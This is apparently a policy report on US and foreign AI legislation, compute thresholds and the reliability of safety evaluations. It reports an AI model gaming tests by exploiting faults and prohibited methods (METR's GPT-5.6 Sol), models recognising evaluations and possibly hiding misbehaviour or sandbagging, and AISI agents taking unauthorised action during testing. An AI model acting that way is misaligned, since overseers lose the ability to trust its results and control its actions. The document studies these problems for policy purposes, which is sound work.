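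Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train and earn their operators at least $500 million a year. It would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, but it was still in committee in late November.

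### Slowing down by agreement

Some AI executives want to slow AI development without being required to get permission first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that developers "must slow the pace". He warned that within a year an incident like the one at Hugging Face could end with AI "taking over the entire internet" (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

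The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Khanna replied that Amodei had not gone "nearly far enough" and should support a ban on self-improving AI.

Earlier appeals asked for something closer to a ban. In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A later statement, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

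| Proposal | What it asks for | Who could stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence; for other advanced AI, a pause and then a licence | The new department |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | A temporary ban on self-improving AI | A new agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to shut systems down | Homeland Security, after an incident |
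| Amodei's essay | Coordinated slowing | Nobody, unless companies or governments agree on a limit |

### Vague terms and long prison sentences

The definition of superintelligence is the easiest part of the Sanders bill to attack. "Human" performance could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. If it means an average adult, a prosecutor could argue that a model already on sale qualifies as superintelligence.

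The sponsors have already changed the wording. The early September summary that MeriTalk cites covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later wording requires a system to exceed people in most domains. A model that beats people in 40 of 100 fields and equals them in 35 would probably have fallen under the earlier wording but not the later one.

Casar also wants to ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include deceiving people and helping to design weapons. He and Sanders say in their release that existing AI models can hack into computers and create new viruses. The department could order a developer to remove such abilities, but the same skill can help a criminal find a flaw in hospital software or help a company find and fix it.

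Supporters can reply that legislators don't have to define every danger in the statute, because they can require approval for any model above some size and let the department write detailed rules. A developer with an approval would then know it is acting lawfully. This answers the objection well for the licence but less well for the permanent ban, because a court could strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it prohibits.

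### Rivals abroad

House Speaker Mike Johnson says that rushing to regulate would make the United States "lose the race to China". Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

The bill addresses this by seeking agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls. Khanna wants a verifiable US-China treaty banning self-improving AI. He argues in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* that China doesn't want to lose control of its models either.

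Whether a treaty could work depends on what each country thinks it would gain by cheating. Suppose a country assigns a value of 4 to both slowing down, 3 to racing alone, 2 to both racing and 0 to slowing down alone. If it believes the other will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Slowing down is better when *q* is above two thirds. Inspections can help by making each side more confident that the other will slow down.

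If racing alone is worth 5, racing is always better, and inspections aren't enough without penalties. Khanna's argument implies that the value is closer to 3, because a country that wins the race may then lose control of its own system. Some industry leaders seem to prefer pausing if others do too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's office.

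President Trump doesn't seem to share these preferences. He told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". America would still be ahead after a pause shorter than its lead, but the Sanders bill ties the length of the pause to the department's progress, so the pause could easily last longer than the lead.

### Power over who may build

Licensing can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain, by raising costs proportionally more for smaller competitors. If preparing an application costs $30 million, it adds 3% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triples the cost for a start-up that would otherwise spend $15 million. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that even a shutdown rule could create a "false baseline of safety", where companies do no more than the government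 requires.

Supporters can exempt small models, and Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems. Only a few companies can afford frontier training, so requiring a licence for it would exclude fewer competitors than the objection suggests. A safety case is also harder to treat as a checklist, because the developer has to defend the safety of its particular model. But a start-up that grew would eventually need a licence, and its established rivals would have more experience dealing with the department.

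Requiring permission would give officials power that a president could abuse by delaying a disfavoured laboratory's application, much as critics fear with export controls. Published criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court would reduce this danger.

Forkast reports that all the G20 countries endorsed principles in September that advise against creating new AI-specific bodies and favour existing regulators for each sector. This approach works for a diagnostic tool, which a health regulator can examine, but it leaves out a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to use.

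### Permission to speak

Requiring a licence to publish a newspaper would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. An appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech. A developer that was denied a licence could argue that its model is a form of expression, or that its customers have a right to receive the model's answers.

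Supporters can reply that they want to regulate what a system can do, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, regardless of the opinions it expresses. The law on this is unsettled. In 2025, the judge in *Garcia*, the case about the boy who used Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The reply is strongest when the licence depends on containment and hacking ability, and weaker when it depends on what the model tells people. Officials could probably justify refusing a model that gives weapons instructions. If they could also refuse one for spreading "misinformation", they would have some of the power over political speech that Chinese regulators have.

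## Which models and companies the rules should cover

A law that requires a licence, an audit or a published framework has to define whom it covers. Legislators have used four kinds of criteria: the computation a developer used for training, the revenue it earns, the money it spends on AI, and what its model can do. Criteria that are too narrow exempt dangerous models, while criteria that are too broad make officials and small companies spend time on harmless ones.

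### The thresholds compared

| Law or bill | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue | AI spending | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | None | None | "High impact capabilities", which the law presumes above the compute line; the Commission can also designate smaller models |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties | None | None |
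| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | None | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | None | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | None for safety duties | None | Most advanced technology, with broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ | Over 36 months: above $50 million (large), above $5 billion (very large) | Over 36 months: at least $1 billion (large), at least $10 billion (very large) | None |

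The three states agree so closely because New York and Illinois copied California. New York's law originally defined covered developers by the cost of their computing (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*), but legislators replaced that test with California's revenue figure (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois's law uses the same two numbers as California's (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

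An earlier version of California's bill covered more companies and models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and dropped models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, which the legislature can ignore.

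According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a model must meet all of South Korea's conditions to fall under Article 32. Article 32 therefore doesn't apply to a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, however dangerous it is.

### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. The total is therefore roughly

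*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold, though the extra data may improve the model only a little. With 20 trillion tokens, a model would need about 833 billion parameters to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

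Many models are sparse, meaning each token passes through only part of the network. For these, *N* is the number of active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wrongly put the model over every threshold in the table.

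The formula covers only the main training run. The American laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would exceed the American threshold.

### What training compute leaves out

Compute is a good indicator of capability if developers improve their models mainly by making training runs larger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a growing share of improvement comes from other sources. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how governments regulate models. Their paper collects other people's results and contains no new experiments.

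One way to improve a model's performance is to use more computation when it runs, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and combine the best parts. With such a technique, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. By the formula above, a model of that size would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

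This extra computation is small compared with training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If criminals used a model with 100 billion parameters to make 10,000 attempts at breaking into a hospital, each a million tokens long, they would use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 0.02% of the computation used in the 15-trillion-token training run, and it doesn't count towards any threshold.

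Tools and scaffolding can also make a model more capable. Scaffolding is the software around a model that divides up a task, gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Once somebody has worked out a good scaffold, others can copy it almost for free.

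Goemans and colleagues also consider restricted assets, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. It is hard to say how far this applies to secret data, because outsiders can't test it.

Better training methods also make training compute a less reliable measure. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens this way takes only 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the larger model took a hundred times as much. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed. If they halved it every year for a given ability, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, which is below both the EU and American thresholds.

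This evidence shows that a model below a threshold can do things that once required a model above it, but not how often such a model becomes dangerous. Critics can point out that Big Sleep and most other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that more people gain access to dangerous abilities as cheaper models improve, even if the best systems still need the best models. Their reply is sound, and it matters most for attacks that don't require the best model, which may include many attacks on hospitals with old software.

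The paper recommends that developers keep evaluating a model after release, watch public code and leaderboards for new ways to enhance it, and forecast how much more capable it could become. It doesn't recommend abandoning rules about models, but it also asks researchers to examine rules for four other targets: systems built on models, companies, interactions between agents, and the cloud services that run agents. A cloud provider might, for example, notice a customer using an unusual amount of computation to search for software flaws. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on that scale would be lawful or commercially viable, since it could expose customers' private data.

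### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism, because they need compute only as an easy way to decide which models should get a thorough examination, not as a measure of danger. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

California's law includes similar considerations. According to the text in AGORA, it directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well. Outsiders have more trouble verifying it because many developers keep their parameter and token counts secret, but they can estimate it. Schwab and colleagues used published estimates to place the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere below 10²⁶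 FLOP.

In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF calls compute thresholds "blunt" and prefers oversight of how systems perform. A blunt filter is acceptable if a later step corrects its mistakes. In the EU, a provider can argue that a large model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a small one that isn't. California, New York and Illinois have no such step, so compute alone determines which models their laws cover. Compute is therefore much easier to defend as a first filter in the EU's law than in the American ones.

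The thresholds will also need adjusting. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the covered models will by then be well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. However, better algorithms and distillation let developers build capable models with less training compute, which may justify lowering it.

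Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP turned out to be excellent at designing viruses, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover models like it.

### Regulating the company

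Some researchers would base the rules on the company instead. A developer's incentives, staffing and internal rules affect all its models, including those it never releases. A duty on the company can also cover the tools and scaffolds it builds. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a company policy requiring further review before anyone lets a model reason for much longer than usual.

None of the American laws does this fully, although they all use revenue. A company must meet the compute threshold before its revenue matters, so a firm that earned $10 billion but trained nothing above 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties. A covered company has to apply its framework only to its frontier models. If it distilled one of them into a small model that was nearly as good at hacking, the framework wouldn't have to cover the small model.

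Revenue is easy to verify but is a poor measure of danger. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory whose first product earned $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, which prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by moving its AI work to a subsidiary with little revenue. South Korea uses revenue only to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Its draft decree set the thresholds at 1 trillion won in total revenue or 10 billion won from AI services, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*.

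Spending is probably a better sign than revenue that a company is developing frontier models, since it has to buy chips and hire researchers before it can build one. But a spending test on a single model becomes looser as chips get cheaper. A liability bill in the Illinois General Assembly covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as much of it to train a model before reaching the cost limit.

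A company test can also miss a smaller developer with a dangerous model. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. Goemans and colleagues add that a company's internal safety rules can turn into box-ticking. They regard company rules as a foundation for other rules, which seems right. The duties could apply to every model a covered company makes, but a law would still need another way to cover dangerous models from other developers.

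### Triggers based on capability

A capability trigger seems to solve the problem directly, because the rules would apply to any model that could do something dangerous, whoever made it and however little it cost to make. The US government's voluntary testing process already uses this kind of trigger for hacking.

Capability triggers are difficult to apply because somebody has to test the model first. If developers have to test only models they believe to be dangerous, a careless developer will test nothing, but if every developer has to test, a university that trains a small translation model has to pay for a biological weapons evaluation. The trigger also depends on how reliable the tests are and how hard the testers try. A model that fails a hacking test with a simple scaffold may pass with a better one six months later, so improvements made outside the model are nearly as much of a problem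 for capability triggers as for compute triggers.

Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is more precise than asking what the model can do in general. Legislators might ask, for instance, whether a criminal group with $100,000 and three months could use the model to break into a hospital network. That is easier to test than an absolute limit, and legislators could change the budget as computing became cheaper.

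The EU's combination is probably the best arrangement. It sets a compute threshold low enough to cover models early, and officials can add or remove a model later based on evidence of its capability. It would be stronger if the duties also covered the smaller models of companies already under the law. The drawback is that a small developer can't be sure officials won't designate its model.

### Open-weight models and later modifiers

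A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Researchers can then examine the model closely, and small companies can build on it without depending on a supplier. But users can remove its safeguards, nobody can monitor all the copies, and regulators can't recall them.

Compute thresholds apply to open and closed models alike. The EU exempts open-source providers from some paperwork unless the model has systemic risk. California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights counts. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing the weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment and a new transparency report. This is sensible because a model that was safe enough when offered only through a monitored service may not be safe once anyone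 can change it.

Open-weight models make the gains from extra computation more important. If longer reasoning lets an open model match a closed one, attackers can download the open model instead of trying to get past the closed model's safeguards. They can then run it on their own machines, where neither the developer nor a licensing office can stop them.

The rules may also need to cover people who modify models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This threshold spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their customers, but it misses dangerous modifications that take little compute. For example, if that model has 100 billion parameters, removing its refusals by training it on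 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the original compute.

The American texts are less clear about firms that modify existing models. All of them count the compute used for later modifications together with that of the original training run. California's definition and the matching one from the New York State Assembly (2026) limit "frontier developer" to a person who has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to be exempt. The FRONTIER Act and the engrossed version of the Illinois law omit that wording. Read literally, they might make a firm that spent $500 on fine-tuning a frontier developer that must write its own transparency reports, though a court would probably hesitate to read them that way.

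For open models, it makes sense to put most of the burden on the original developer, which can fine-tune the model before release to see what others could do with it. A firm that makes a model much more dangerous, for example by building an expert hacking agent on top of it, should have duties of its own. Goemans and colleagues support this but admit that regulators would struggle to find such firms among the many that build harmless products.

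### Measuring what each trigger misses

A fair comparison would start with a sample of models of all sizes, including open models and modified ones. Testers would give each model the same tools and the same amount of compute, then record which ones crossed a fixed level of danger in hacking or biology. They would repeat the tests six and twelve months later, when better scaffolds were available. They would also need each model's training compute and its developer's revenue and spending.

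They could then count the dangerous models that each trigger missed. The triggers would have to cover the same number of models, since a trigger that covers more models will tend to miss fewer dangerous ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers 20 models and misses three of the dangerous ones, while a company test covers 40 and misses two. If a lower compute threshold that also covered 40 models missed only one, compute would be the better trigger.

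Governments are not well placed to collect these data. UK AISI concentrates on models that represent jumps in capability, so it may rarely examine dangerous models that are less advanced. California's incident reports will have the same gap, because SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the thresholds by 1 January 2027, and will probably do so without knowing how many dangerous models fall below the current compute threshold.

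## Whether safety evaluations can support legal decisions

Capability triggers need reliable tests, and so do licences, the EU's evaluation duties and the assessments an IVO would make. An official who has to decide about a model wants to know four things:

| Question | How testers approach it | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Give it a hard task in a simulated setting | Could it break into a hospital's network? |
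| Will it? | Watch what it does when it has a chance to cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions | Would it attack when nobody had asked it to? |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Try to get past refusals and monitoring | Could criminals get its help? |
| How much harm would follow? | Combine test results with information about attackers, targets and defences | How many hospitals would close, and for how long? |

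Most current tests cover only what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of research on each stage of risk management, warns that such tests can't measure risk by themselves.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Some of the best public evidence comes from UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range it used in April 2026, a small company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

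In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. That rise could be luck, since a gap at least that wide would appear more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also completed a second range that the earlier one had not. If an official had recorded in April that Mythos Preview couldn't complete that second range, the record would have been out of date within weeks.

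The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security and that its designers left no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the work took five months, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

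Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence. With 95% confidence, the model's true success rate on this range is above about 78%. But the range was easier than the institute intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a configuration error let the models start with more access to internal systems than planned. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits:

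- The testers had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No security staff were watching the network or responding to the attack.
- The network was small, with no real users or cloud services.
- The institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Other choices probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI says better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. In its separate set of shorter hacking tasks, it caps the amount of text a model may process so that it can compare models over time, but it acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. An official deciding whether to restrict a model would rather know its maximum ability, even if the result were harder to compare with last year's.

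### A biology trial with 153 novices

A model can also be dangerous because it helps people do things they couldn't do alone, and testing this requires human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices were asked to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

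About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

Few novices succeeded with AI help, even though AI models had scored well on written biology tests. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but the trial is too small to rule out a moderate one. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI on the completion rate runs from a drop of nine percentage points to a rise of six, and a six-point rise would nearly double the rate. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial can't show whether the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

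### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

When the research non-profit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

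GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test or used methods the task had prohibited. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. Its estimate depends heavily on how it counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
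| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but not under either of the others. There is a case for counting cheating as failure, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the work. But it has shown some skill at breaking rules, which may be what the official is worried about. Legislators could fix the counting method in advance, which would make results more consistent and harder for a developer to dispute, but not more accurate.

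METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable expert judgment, but part of the evidence came from the model's developer, and a court would find the judgment harder to review than a measured score.

### Models that recognise tests

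The cheating is also evidence of how the model behaves, although METR mainly meant to measure its abilities. METR found it partly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open. If OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

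A pass mark for good behaviour is hard to use in law, because a model could meet it by being honest or by being good at hiding. METR's reassurance also has limits, because catching models that hide things clumsily doesn't show that evaluators would catch models that hide them carefully.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured a related ability by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Newer models may well do better.

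A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that does could follow every rule during testing and break some of them when customers use it. It could also do badly on purpose when testers measure its hacking skills. A failed attempt is therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a successful one, even before considering how many attempts the testers made.

### How many clean trials are enough

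The 3/*n* rule for side effects in drug trials also applies to a model's failures. Suppose a model has probability *p* of a certain failure in each trial, such as giving a stranger working attack code. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

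Testers need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence. If each trial cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, like a Zero Energy attempt, the testing would cost about $500 million and take more than 5,000 years of running time, though testers could run many trials at once. Single-question tests are far cheaper. But even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handled a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

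The calculation also holds only for conditions like those in the test. If testers ask the same 1,000 questions 3,000 times each, they get three million answers but cover only 1,000 situations. The result might not apply to a user who writes in another language or connects the model to new tools. Criminals are a further problem because they look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random, and they can reuse and share any they find.

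This affects safeguards most, because a safeguard has to work nearly every time. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many safeguards for frontier models are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. The Zero Energy results don't show how well safeguards work, since the testers had switched them off.

The same arithmetic shows why it is easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete UK AISI's range in ten attempts. With so few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/*n*, and it gives an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that would succeed one time in four. An attacker who made 20 attempts with such a model would very likely succeed at least once.

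### What is missing between a score and an estimate of harm

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and focuses on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

If a new model doubles the previous score on a hacking test, an analyst who wants to estimate the damage to hospitals still needs information the test doesn't provide: how many criminal groups would use the model, how often they would attack, and which hospitals have weak defences. The analyst also has to subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without AI, which the test doesn't measure either.

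One method that Jackson and colleagues review starts with the damage attackers already do without AI. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given test score would raise the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A computer draws at random from these estimates thousands of times to produce a range for annual damage. The method usefully makes every assumption visible, but the link between the score and the harm comes from expert opinion, and few people know both hacking and AI well enough to give a good one.

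The probabilities of an attack's steps are also hard to combine. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. Suppose an attack has four steps, and analysts think an AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, so treating the steps as independent gives about a 6% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But a strong model would complete the attack 66% of the time and a weak one almost never, so the correct average is about 33%, roughly five times as high. Modelling the links between steps takes more data, because five factors have ten pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45.

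Analysts can also model only the scenarios they think of, so their totals tend to be too low. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty. Regulators assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the events whose probabilities would need to be estimated.

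Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. Repeating the exercise would identify more of the possible disasters, but it couldn't show that the estimated probabilities were right.

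Checking those probabilities is harder still. An insurer can compare a flood model with a century of flood records, but no AI catastrophe of the kind these models describe has happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by testing its assumption about how much AI helps a novice against the result of a randomised trial. Analysts can also vary each uncertain number to see whether the conclusion changes.

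Risk models may be good enough for some legal decisions but not others. Two models' estimates of the annual damage from AI-assisted attacks might differ tenfold, while both predict that account monitoring would prevent more of it than stricter refusals. A regulator could use the shared prediction to decide which safeguard to require first, but couldn't use either model to certify that the risk is below a legal limit. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

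Numerical models can also push attention towards harms that are easy to count. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to estimate clearly, so a risk model could rank a well-documented type of fraud above them simply because losses from fraud can be measured in money.

### Who runs the test

| Tester | Access | Timing | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
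| Developer | Everything, including training data and internal records | Any time, including during training | Chooses what to publish, apart from what the law requires |
| Contractor | Whatever the developer grants | When the developer grants access, often shortly before release | Depends on the contract |
| State institute | By agreement for closed models; unrestricted for published weights | Before release if the developer agrees | Can publish, unless an agreement or the government prevents it |

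Developers can run the most thorough tests, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside testers have less reason to hide problems but often have too little access to find them. Ziosi and colleagues cite research that testing only a model's outputs misses risks and isn't enough for a rigorous assessment. Testers may also need to examine the training data or the model's internal workings, which developers hesitate to allow because the material could leak. Outside testers also have reason to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them.

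METR got fairly good access to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says the company checked only for confidential information and that this review didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under similar terms.

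Even a contractor that resists pressure may not be able to choose what it examines. Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer selected and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes stop publication of negative results. Such arrangements may also favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how people use a model. Possible remedies include pooled funding, assignment of assessors by regulators in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

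State testers don't depend on a developer's fees. UK AISI published the Zero Energy results with a long account of their weaknesses, including its own configuration error. UK AISI can also work with other governments, as it did in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of a Chinese model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as some Chinese companies do, testers don't need its permission to test the model, though by then attackers have the model too.

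Timing is a weakness of state testing. The Zero Energy results came out on 1 December, when public versions of the Astra models already existed. UK AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own agents took unauthorised action during an evaluation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its testing. If a law had required AISI's approval before release, developers would have had to wait or the government would have had to waive the test.

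### Precaution and false assurance

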